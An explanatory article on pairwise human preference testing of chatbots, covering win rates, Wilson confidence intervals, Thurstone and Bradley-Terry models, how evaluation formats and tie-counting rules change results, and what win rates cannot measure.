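# Pairwise human preference tests of chatbot responses: win rates, Wilson confidence intervals and what they can show

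## What a pairwise preference test is

In a pairwise preference test, people read two chatbot responses to the same message, or two whole conversations, and say which they prefer. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system won against the other. Developers use these tests to decide whether a new model improves on an old one or on a competitor's. The win rate often comes with a confidence interval, a range meant to show how far chance alone could have moved the win rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), for example, uses it for the win rates of four chatbots.

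### An example with 200 votes

Suppose a developer wants to compare two systems, A and B. The developer writes 10 prompts (a prompt is the message a user types), collects one reply from each system to each prompt, and recruits 20 people as raters. Each rater reads all 10 pairs of replies and picks the better reply in each. Of the resulting 200 votes, A wins 116 and B wins 84, so A's win rate is 58%.

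The numbers are invented, and the set-up is simpler than most real ones because raters can't call a tie and all of them finish. Real studies usually discard some data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour by raters.

The developer in the example takes two precautions. One is blinding, which means that the raters do not know which system wrote which reply. Otherwise, someone who admires a company might vote for that company. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a version simple enough to copy. The researchers put each comparison in a spreadsheet row, with the two replies in random order and no system names, and kept the key in a private file that they used only after the voting ended.

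The other precaution is to show the two replies in random order. If A's reply always stood on the left, a habit of favouring the left would look like a preference for A. People may not have such a habit. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, whereas one of the three language models that judged the same kind of pairs chose it more than 60% of the time. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese-language preference data, also found no significant lean among its human annotators. Developers shuffle the replies anyway because it takes almost no effort. Shuffling does not correct individual votes, though. A rater who always clicks on the left will give A about half of their votes, which moves the win rate towards 50%.

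Developers ask people to judge chatbot replies because many requests have no answer key. A developer can check replies to a multiplication problem against a key, but two quite different replies to "help me write to a friend whose father has died" could both be good. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observe in *Chatbot Arena*, their account of a public voting site, that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish. Developers may also want a human judgement of the whole reply in fields with plenty of settled knowledge. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared blinded answers to questions that had come up in the care of patients.

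### Why compare instead of rate

Pairwise votes avoid a problem with having raters score each reply from 1 to 5 and averaging the scores, which is that raters use the scale differently. Suppose one rater gives A's reply a 5 and B's a 4, and a stricter rater gives them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer A's reply, and a vote records that agreement, but their scores for each reply differ by two points. If everyone scores both systems, the difference in strictness cancels out when one system's average is subtracted from the other's. It does not cancel when different people score different systems, or when a rater gets stricter over the afternoon and happens to see more of B's replies late in the day. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on dialogue systems, also argues for comparison, because choosing between two dialogues doesn't require the rater to hold a standard steady, as a numerical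 scale does.

These differences in how people use a scale can be very large. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings by rating them and by comparing them in pairs, with five specialists for each category of painting. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave extreme scores, a 1 or a 5, only 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time. Some of that spread may come from the paintings, since the three panels judged different ones, but all the specialists had reference paintings to show what each score meant. Their rankings agreed better when they compared paintings in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. However, the specialists made the comparisons after scoring every painting, and Zhao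 and colleagues accept that familiarity may have helped.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, avoided that problem by having each person use only one of the two methods. They ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned about half the people to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the rest to pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons so they could count errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers, and the median time was 84 seconds with comparisons and 305 with numbers.

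This evidence is weaker for chatbots than it looks. The task most similar to judging prose was rating advertising taglines, where the error rates were 29% and 31%. Taglines also have no correct score, so "error" in that task only means that people disagreed.

Comparisons also provide less information than ratings. Shah and colleagues point out that a single comparison yields one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. A more serious problem for a developer is that a win rate doesn't measure absolute quality. A's win rate could be 58% whether both systems were excellent or both were dreadful. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which tried both methods on computer-generated gestures, found no strong reason to prefer either, and recommends ratings for information about quality in general.

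Some qualities may not suit comparison. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators had to say which of two replies was more reasonable, and they struggled whenever both were reasonable. They thought a reply either made sense at that point in the dialogue or didn't, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, uses both individual ratings and comparisons. Annotators score each reply from 1 to 5, then say which one they prefer.

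### Where the method comes from

Paired comparison comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He first required the experimenter to specify what the observer should judge, a step that is still easy to neglect when the question is just "which is better?".

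Thurstone's starting point was that people are inconsistent. The same observer, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, gives different answers. That has not changed: when ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies three days later, they came down on the same side in 68% of 75 cases. Thurstone made use of the inconsistency. If an observer nearly always prefers one specimen, the two must be far apart in perceived quality, and if the observer prefers it only slightly more than half the time, they must be close. In the simplest version of his law, which assumes that the perceived quality of every specimen fluctuates independently and by the same amount, the distance between two specimens is

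$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

where $x_{12}$ is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed proportion of judgements below it. For a proportion of 58% that point is about 0.20, so A would sit about 0.29 units above B. One unit is the standard deviation of the fluctuation in how good a single specimen seems. On this reading, A's lead is less than a third of the ordinary wobble in people's impressions.

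Thurstone's law concerned a single observer, but he thought it could extend to a group of judges if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A panel would be split in this way if half the raters strongly preferred long answers and half strongly disliked them.

Most chatbot rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1928 in work on chess and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). It gives each competitor a positive strength $\pi$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\pi_B)$. With only two systems, the model adds nothing to the win rate, since any two strengths in the ratio 58 to 42 reproduce a 58% win rate. It becomes useful when there are many systems and some pairs have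 been compared more often than others.

### Samples, intervals and coverage

The developer's 200 votes are a sample. The population is all the judgements that the developer would like to know about, from every rater and every conversation of interest. The target quantity is the true win rate in that population, which nobody observes. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* defines the win rate in this sense, as the probability that raters judge A better than B. The sample proportion, 116 out of 200 or 58%, is an estimate of the target.

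Another 200 votes would give a somewhat different proportion. The standard error measures how much the proportion would typically vary from one such sample to the next. For independent votes the usual estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The word "independent" matters here, since the votes came from 20 people who each voted ten times.

A confidence interval expresses this variation as a range. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1934. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce a range containing the quantity being estimated 95% of the time. For 116 wins in 200 votes, the 95% Wilson interval for the win rate is about 51% to 65%. This calculation doesn't account for the tendency of one person's votes to resemble each other.

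If A's true win rate is 55% and a thousand developers each run the same test with fresh raters and prompts, they will get varying proportions and therefore varying 95% intervals. About 950 of those intervals will contain 55% if the procedure works as intended. The share that actually contains the true value is the procedure's coverage, which can fall below 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% guarantee applies to a long run of intervals and depends on every assumption behind them, including that nobody picked which results to publish after seeing them.

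A's true win rate and the computed interval of 51% to 65% are both fixed, so the interval either contains the true rate or does not. The theory therefore does not justify saying that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in that interval. Neyman considered this reading, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes his answer as "obviously in the negative".

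Morey and colleagues use a deliberately silly procedure to show the difference between how often a method succeeds and the probability that a single result is correct. The procedure estimates a population's average by drawing two numbers from the population. If the first is larger than the second, it reports an interval that contains every number. Otherwise, it reports an empty interval. Half of all the intervals contain the true average, so this is a valid 50% procedure. Yet anyone who looks at a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the average. The Wilson interval is a far more sensible procedure, but the same distinction applies to it.

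Training does not seem to protect people from the mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students and professionals read statistics. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and about 2% recognised all six as false. More experienced respondents did no better. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, and people still disagree about whether softer words such as "plausible" are acceptable. Some statisticians prefer the term "compatibility intervals". That term suits the example fairly well, since true win rates between 51% and 65% are reasonably compatible with the votes, given the assumptions. Giving a probability for the true win rate requires a Bayesian interval. *Improving statistical reporting in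 psychology* explains that such an interval needs further assumptions about which values were plausible beforehand.

### Three questions about the 58%

A developer who announces that "users prefer A, 58% to 42%" has run together three questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

A win rate from 200 votes is imprecise because it might have come out at 52% or 64% by chance, even with the same systems and the same kind of voters.

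The result may not generalise. The developer wants to know about users at large and their future prompts, but the votes came from 20 people and 10 prompts. A million more votes on those 10 prompts would make the count extremely precise but wouldn't show how A does on other prompts.

The raters said which reply they liked better, which may not reflect the quality the developer cares about. A claim that chatbot A converses better or sounds more natural also needs evidence that raters' preferences are related to that quality, and not to something else, such as the reply being longer or more flattering.

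## How judgements are collected and how the format changes the result

The developer who got 58% wrote the prompts, asked raters to judge replies to messages they hadn't typed, limited each conversation to a single reply, ruled out ties and asked only which reply was better. Other researchers make different choices on each point, and these choices can change a win rate considerably. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the same two chatbots in several formats. When raters were asked which "sounds more human", one chatbot won 93% of conversations under one format and 54% of comparisons under another.

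### Who writes the prompts and who judges the replies

A developer who writes the prompts controls what the test covers and can reuse them on later models. But the mix of prompts partly determines which model wins. Chiang and colleagues grouped visitors' requests to Chatbot Arena by topic, took 30 from each of several topics, and had a GPT-4 model judge the replies of GPT-4 and the open model Llama-2-70b-chat. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. A developer's choice of prompts could therefore produce almost any win rate between those two, even unintentionally.

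Raters who type their own prompts determine the mix of prompts in the test, and they know what they wanted from each one. Someone who asked for a packing list for a week away with two small children can tell whether the list would do, whereas a stranger reading the exchange has to guess. However, nobody can run the same test twice, because the prompts change. If A beats B in March and loses in June, A may have got worse, or people may have started asking about other things.

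Smith and colleagues suspect that people find it harder to rate conversations they took no part in, but researchers often use outside readers because they can show one conversation to many raters and reuse it years later. Outside readers can also take the time to check facts, whereas Arena visitors know what they asked for but may not know whether the answer is true. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of Arena comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama-2-13b was 89% and 87% by two students' votes, and 81% by the visitors' own votes. The students disagreed with visitors somewhat more than with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

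### One reply or a whole conversation

Comparing single replies is quick, but some faults only appear over several turns. If a chatbot keeps asking whether the user has any pets, each reply looks fine on its own. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) designed *ACUTE-EVAL* to catch such faults by comparing whole dialogues. Raters see two complete conversations side by side, one between system A and a person, the other between system B and the same or a different person. The systems' lines appear in colour and the people's in grey. The rater answers one question by picking one of the two systems.

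Each system in this design has its own conversation, so it can steer where the conversation goes. If A asks good questions, its conversation gets more interesting and A earns the credit. But A can also earn credit for having a chatty partner. Li and colleagues wanted raters to judge the system independently of the person it talked to, which is hard because a lively message makes a lively reply easier. With many conversations per system and randomly assigned partners, differences between partners should average out, though they still add noise.

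Li and colleagues also tested self-chat, in which one system plays both speakers, so researchers can produce conversations without human partners at almost no cost. The systems ranked in the same order as they had with human partners, except for a model from the company Hugging Face, which beat a simple baseline in 55% of comparisons when it had talked with people but only 26% when it had talked to itself. Its conversations with itself quickly degenerated, a fault that users might never encounter. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes a sensible compromise of using self-chat for some choices during development, where conversations with people would have cost too much, and saving those conversations for the final stage.

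Per-turn comparison also covers many turns, but the rater chooses between two replies at each one. The rater chats with what looks like a single partner, while two systems each reply to every message. The reply the rater picks becomes part of the conversation, and both systems continue from it when the rater sends the next message. By the fourth turn, a system may be continuing a conversation in which its opponent wrote most of the earlier replies.

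### The question and the buttons

The question "Which is better?" leaves raters to decide what counts. A more specific question, such as "Which speaker sounds more human?", narrows the judgement, provided that raters understand it in the same way. Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of questions about how engaging, interesting, human and knowledgeable a speaker seems. For each wording, they collected about 20 votes on the same pair of conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak, repetitive chatbot. They kept wordings for which a large share of raters gave the same answer.

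Agreement varied with the wording of the question. For interestingness, it was 87% when the question asked raters to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to name the more interesting one. It was 70% when the question was "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" For humanness, agreement was 77% when the question asked which speaker "sounds more human", and 71% when it asked raters to suppose that one speaker was a bot and guess which one was human.

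These differences are weak evidence about wording. With about 20 votes per question, the gap between 87% and 70% is only three or four votes, which chance could easily produce. Li and colleagues used a single hand-picked pair of conversations for each task, so a wording that worked well on that pair might do worse on others. They also acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that raters read the question as intended. If everyone took "more human" to mean "less repetitive", agreement would be excellent, but raters would be judging repetition. Even so, testing the wording beforehand takes little effort, and later papers, including *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, have reused these questions.

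The answer options also affect the win rate. ACUTE-Eval has no tie button, so a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one of the two chatbots. If such raters pick at random, their votes split evenly and move the win rate towards 50%. A tie button lets them record that they saw no difference, but the researcher then needs a rule for counting ties. Hurried raters may also use the button to avoid hard comparisons.

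### The same chatbots in five formats

Smith and colleagues set out to learn how much the format matters by holding the chatbots fixed. They used four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook AI Research that is primitive by current standards. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), had learned from Reddit discussions, and had then received extra training on dialogue. They compared it with three others:

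- the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens, or word fragments
- a much smaller model with 90 million parameters
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit but had no extra dialogue training

For each pair of systems, the researchers asked which one raters would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. They collected answers in five formats. Three were comparisons: the per-turn and per-dialogue formats described above, and a per-dialogue comparison of self-chats. For the other two, raters chatted with one system at a time, marked whether each reply was human-like, and likewise for the other qualities, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. To put these ratings on the same scale as the comparisons, the researchers drew ratings of two systems at random and counted how often one system's rating was higher.

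The conversations were short and somewhat artificial. The rater played a character described in two sentences, the first message was always "Hi!", and each side spoke six times. The researchers removed raters for faults such as writing very short, repeated or offensive messages. This left an average of 231 votes for each per-turn comparison, usually six per conversation, and 324 for each per-dialogue comparison. The formats that rated one system at a time produced an average of 411 judgements of single replies and 68 scores for whole conversations. Each pairwise test took raters about six hours in total.

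The main BlenderBot model's win rates on the humanness question were as follows.

| Opponent | Per-turn comparison | Per-dialogue comparison | Per-dialogue, self-chat | One system at a time, each reply | One system at a time, whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Smaller model | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |

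The most important result here is in the bottom row. Dialogue training appears to make a chatbot sound far more human when judged per turn, but a developer who had only the per-dialogue figure might conclude that it makes hardly any difference. Chance doesn't explain the gap. Even if the 93% came from only 24 conversations, about the fewest that the reported numbers allow, its 95% Wilson interval would start at roughly 76%.

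Smith and colleagues suggest that the format changed what raters noticed. The model without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context. Someone who has just typed a message notices at once when a reply ignores it, especially when a sensible alternative appears beside it, but someone reading two finished conversations between strangers may skim past the same reply. The raters' written reasons fit this explanation. Those who chose the dialogue-trained model used words like "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges", while those who chose its opponent tended to mention particular topics, such as Paris or robots.

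Per-turn tests add the chosen reply to the conversation, which may have widened the gap further. Since the dialogue-trained model won most turns, its opponent usually had to continue a conversation shaped by the other model's replies. A system that does this badly loses more turns, even if it would have done acceptably in its own conversations. Smith and colleagues did not test this.

Part of the gap comes from how the votes were counted. Over all six turns, the main BlenderBot model won 81% of the votes on humanness. Leaving out the first turn, when most replies are greetings, raised the figure to 84%. A winner-takes-all rule, which counts each conversation once and credits it to the system that won more of the remaining five turns, produced the 93% figure.

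Winner-takes-all enlarges almost any lead. If a system wins each turn with probability 0.84, and the turns are independent, the chance that it wins at least three of five is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.84^{k}\,0.16^{5-k} \approx 0.97$$

A win rate of 60% per turn would likewise become 68% per conversation. The observed 93% is a little below 97%, as expected if votes within a conversation tend to go the same way. Both figures correctly describe the same votes, but 84% is the share of turns won, while 93% is the share of conversations in which the majority of turns were won. Of the 39 points between 93% and 54%, the counting rule and the dropped first turn account for 12. The other 27 points remain even if every turn counts equally.

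Smith and colleagues chose the rule that separated the systems most. They expected the main model to be better, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive test. That is a reasonable way to look for sensitivity, but it can't show which figure is more accurate, because nobody had an independent measure of how human the chatbots sounded. The 93% comes from people choosing in the middle of a conversation, and the 54% from people reading finished ones. Smith and colleagues also tried pooling one per-turn vote with every five votes on self-chats, which gave 65%. That figure depends on the ratio of the two kinds of vote, and it is hard to say what it measures.

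No format gave the largest lead in every comparison. In the comparison with the smaller model, scoring whole conversations one system at a time gave the largest lead on all three questions. In the reply-length comparison, the results depended most clearly on whether raters saw one system or two together. On humanness, the version with longer replies won 77% to 83% of the time when raters saw both systems, and 52% to 59% when they rated one at a time. Smith and colleagues think the side-by-side display made the difference in length easier to see, and that raters tended to like longer replies. Users usually see only one reply, so a side-by-side test may give weight to a difference they would hardly notice.

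In the per-turn format, win rates were usually similar whether raters chose the system they preferred, the more human one or the more interesting one. The researchers could not tell whether the qualities occur together or whether raters answered every question with a general impression. Raters distinguished more between the qualities when they judged one system at a time, with all three questions on the same screen. They marked 70% of the main model's replies as human-like but 44% as interesting. Seeing the questions together may have reminded raters that the words mean different things.

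The experiment compared only three pairs of old chatbots, so it can't show how large these effects are today. Smith and colleagues say that firm advice would require many more pairs. Current systems rarely ignore what the user has just said, so a 39-point gap between two of them seems unlikely. But the experiment does show that a claim about which chatbot "sounds more human" is incomplete without the test format.

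### Arena, HUMAINE and SEAL Showdown

Three current projects collect judgements in quite different ways. Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website. HUMAINE is a project of Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. SEAL Showdown belongs to the data company Scale AI.

| | Arena's standard battles | HUMAINE | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anyone who visits the site | Paid participants in the US and UK | Registered users of Scale AI's chat application |
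| Prompt | Whatever the visitor types | A topic that the participant picks for the study | The user's next message in an ordinary chat |
| Minimum before voting | One reply from each system | Three turns with each system | One reply from each system |
| Starting point | Usually a new conversation | A new conversation | A chat already under way with one of the two systems |
| Possible answers | A, B, tie, both bad | A, B, tie | Left, right, both good, both bad |

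Arena's visitors choose to take part, and they vote on answers to their own requests. Two anonymous models answer, and a visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with both. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals the models' names after the vote and picks new models for the next message. This design brings in a very wide range of prompts and, Arena (2026) reports, more than 82 million votes, but it gives Arena little control over who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. In their data from early 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes provided little evidence about how a system handles a long conversation.

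HUMAINE collects more detailed judgements and more information about its raters. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people at £9 an hour and selected them by age, ethnicity and politics, which later allowed comparisons between groups. Participants chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once. Half of the conversations ran to six turns or more, and the task typically took about 15 minutes. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and fewer than 1.6% of participants were removed after three warnings. Participants then compared the models on four specific qualities and named an overall winner. They could choose a tie on any question, and did so far more often on some questions than on others. Unlike visitors who come to a site with their own reason for using it, paid participants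 have to think of something to talk about. They may also care less whether the answers are good.

HUMAINE sends each of the participant's messages to both models. Petrova and colleagues argue that separate conversations could become too different to compare fairly. If one model gave a short answer and the other a long tutorial, the participant would follow up differently, and the vote would partly reflect those different follow-ups.

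That added control weakens claims about conversation. Suppose a participant asks for help planning a family holiday. Model A asks how old the children are, and model B offers an itinerary. The participant has only one input box. "Six and nine" answers A's question but means little to B, while "Can we make day two shorter?" doesn't answer A's question and refers to a plan that A never made. Neither system can steer its own conversation, so the test gives little credit for drawing people out. ACUTE-Eval does credit steering because it uses separate conversations, but it compares conversations with different partners. Arena has the same limitation as HUMAINE whenever a visitor continues before voting, though it matters less when most conversations are so short.

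SEAL Showdown collects judgements during everyday use. People chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between two replies. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can decline before they see either reply. If they could decline after reading, they might skip the comparisons they found difficult, and the remaining votes would make the systems look further apart. One reply comes from the current model and the other from an opponent, with both names hidden. After the vote, the names appear and the chat continues from the winning reply, or from the current model's reply if there is a tie.

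Comparisons shown during an ongoing chat collect votes from people who were already using a chatbot for something. About 60% of the participants had voted three times or fewer, which suggests casual use. But the current model may have an advantage. The user picked it, and it may have written the earlier replies, so an opponent with a different tone could sound wrong because it breaks the pattern. Scale AI therefore adds a term to its Bradley-Terry model for whether a system was already part of the conversation.

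Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May it has counted the votes towards its rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that these battles include the earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests. It also reports that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena now estimates that advantage and removes it from the scores.

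When a visitor to Arena continues after voting, the site gives the winning reply to both of the new models as part of the conversation. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an older LMArena analysis of ordinary battles, compared scores from the first vote in each session, about 70% of the total, with scores from all votes. Including later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In later rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did better when the previous winning reply came from a Gemini model, while OpenAI's models only sometimes did better after a winning OpenAI reply. If that pattern still holds, a single correction for shared history would be too small for some companies' models and too large for others'.

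### What random order fixes

According to the changelog, users in these converted chats favoured the model on the left. The studies of human judges discussed earlier found no such bias, so it may depend on the setting. Someone whose chat suddenly splits into two replies may just click the first one and carry on.

With shuffled sides, such a habit only pulls the win rate towards 50%, and the size of the pull is easy to calculate. Suppose that A deserves 60% of the votes, but one vote in ten goes to the left-hand reply whatever it contains. If A is always on the left, its win rate comes out at 64%. If chance decides the sides, the expected result depends on $p$, A's win rate among careful votes, and $b$, the share of votes that always go left:

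$$(1-b)\,p + \frac{b}{2}$$

which is 59% in this example. At three careless votes in ten, the result would be 57%.

A researcher can check whether raters favour one side by showing the same system on both sides. Li and colleagues did this for three of their questions, and the votes split close to 50–50 each time. That rules out a strong habit of clicking left, but not random clicking, which also produces an even split.

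Randomizing the side on which each chatbot appears doesn't control for effects of when a reply comes in the conversation. Smith and colleagues related raters' judgements of individual replies to their final score for the conversation, and found that later replies tended to have a stronger relationship with the score. Raters may remember the end of a conversation best, in which case a chatbot that starts badly and finishes well would do better under per-dialogue comparison than under a count that weights every turn equally. The later replies may also have been more important, since the early ones were often small talk.

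The larger BlenderBot model won only 26% to 31% of first turns against the smaller one, depending on the question evaluators were asked, but then drew level or pulled slightly ahead. Smith and colleagues noticed that the larger model began with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often, which may largely explain its early losses. A test that stopped after one reply would have given the smaller model a clear win.

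## What a win rate measures

The developer's 58% is an estimate of a probability. Imagine drawing a prompt at random from all the prompts of interest, having A and B each write a reply, and showing the pair to a rater drawn at random from all the raters of interest. The target quantity is the chance that this rater prefers A's reply. In symbols,

$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,P(r\text{ prefers }a\text{ to }b\text{ on prompt }x)\,\big]$$

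where each $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average: over prompts $x$, over the replies $a$ and $b$ that the two systems might give to that prompt, and over raters $r$. A probability remains inside the brackets because the same rater may choose differently on another day. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the win rate in nearly the same way, but doesn't write out the average over raters.

People easily forget that a win rate is also an average over possible replies. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a mediocre one the next. The developer collected only one reply from each system to each prompt. If A happened to produce an unusually poor reply to one of the ten prompts, all 20 raters judged that reply. Generating a new reply from A for each rater would cover more of A's behaviour with the same number of votes.

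Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that whoever runs the test chooses the prompts and both systems, but doesn't control the preferences, which come from an environment that includes the question and the format. The BlenderBot win rates of 93% and 54% therefore estimate different quantities, and both can be accurate.

A win rate is also an average over prompts, so it can hide large differences between them. If A's true win rate is 58%, A might win 58% of the time on every prompt. Or, if half the prompts are about programming, A might win 90% of the time on those and 26% on the rest.

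Zhang and Ranganath nonetheless prove that, given two requirements, no measure based only on preference data can do better than a win rate. First, when the prompt and each system's reply are fixed, the measure must rise whenever the probability of preferring A's reply rises. Second, if A gives one kind of reply 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, A's score must be the 70–30 weighted average of the scores for the two kinds. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The only measures that meet both requirements are the average above and versions of it that first rescale the probability in the brackets. Both requirements concern how often raters prefer a reply, not how much better it is.

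### Three ways to count ties

Suppose raters can call a tie, and 200 votes give A 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties. At least three figures could be called A's "win rate".

| Rule | Calculation | Win rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 90 / 200 | 45% | How often does a rater prefer A? |
| Decisive votes only | 90 / 150 | 60% | When a rater has a preference, how often is it for A? |
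| Half credit for ties | (90 + 25) / 200 | 57.5% | How often would A win if a coin decided each tie? |

A won 30 more votes than it lost, but its 45% win rate looks like a defeat unless it is read alongside B's 30%. The half-credit figure, which counts each tie as half a win, is comparable to the win rate from a test with no tie button, such as ACUTE-Eval, as long as undecided raters in that test pick at random. If they follow slight leanings instead, the two figures will differ. Cohere uses half credit in *Command A*.

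Half credit and decisive votes always favour the same system, but half credit gives a smaller lead. If $t$ is the share of ties,

$$\text{half-credit rate} - 50\% = (1-t)\,(\text{decisive rate} - 50\%)$$

so with a quarter of the votes tied, a lead of 10 points over an even split becomes 7.5.

The gap can be much wider in real data. In *Recursive Self-Improvement for Long-Horizon Role-Playing Dialogue*, Li and Wu (2026) tested a method that repeatedly revises a role-playing chatbot's memory and instructions. In 600 blinded comparisons with the unrevised chatbot, the revised one had 294 wins, 187 ties and 119 losses. It won 49.00% of all votes and 71.19% of decisive votes, and its win rate with half credit for ties was 64.58%. Li and Wu define and report all three figures, and their abstract gives the counts beside the 71.19%. Fewer than half of all judgements favoured the revised chatbot,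 so readers told only of "a 71% win rate" would overestimate how often it was preferred.

The tie rate is also a finding, and it depends heavily on the question. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues found that participants called a tie 10% of the time when naming an overall winner and 65% when comparing the models on trust, ethics and safety. Suppose model A won 60% of the decisive votes on both questions. Out of 100 votes, it would win 54 to 36 on the first question and 21 to 14 on the second. Discarding ties gives 60% on both questions and hides that about two-thirds of participants saw no difference on the second. Counting each tie as half a win gives 59% and 53.5%.

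A 65% tie rate doesn't show that the models were equally trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar on safety, or that trustworthiness is hard to judge in this setting. A chat about cooking gives a model few chances to behave unethically, so many participants may have had nothing to compare.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three collections of Arena votes, of which roughly 30–40% were ties. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they tied, though ties were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps. A tie may therefore mean only that the prompt was too easy to reveal a difference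 between the models, as when both correctly name the capital of France.

Discarding ties changes what the win rate measures, because it gives less weight to easy prompts and to raters who call more ties. It also leaves fewer votes for the confidence interval. On Arena, a "tie" may mean that both replies were excellent or, if the analyst counts "both are bad" votes as ties, that both were useless. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of wins, losses and each kind of tie, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

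### How much better is not in the vote

Suppose chatbots A and B answer questions about medicines. B's answers are always adequate. A's are slightly clearer than B's in 90% of cases but get the dose badly wrong in the other 10%. Even if raters notice every error, A wins 90% of the votes.

A win rate leaves out how much better one reply is than another, however many votes are collected. Suppose a slightly clearer reply gains 1 point and a wrong dose loses 20. Over 100 questions, A gains 90 points for clearer replies and loses 200 for wrong doses, so B is the better system by a wide margin. B is better whenever a wrong dose loses more than nine times as many points as a clearer reply gains.

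A win rate gives some indication of how easily raters can tell two replies apart, which is the kind of distance Thurstone measured. But an easily noticed difference may be trivial. If two replies were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone would choose the correct one. Important differences can also be hard to notice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the replies are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden, such as a plausible but false claim. Both kinds can produce votes close to 50–50.

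Xing also used an experiment to measure how much a single choice reveals about the size of a difference. In it, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the true angles. Over 31,854 trials, a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Chatbot developers could record response times too, though these would also depend on the length of the replies.

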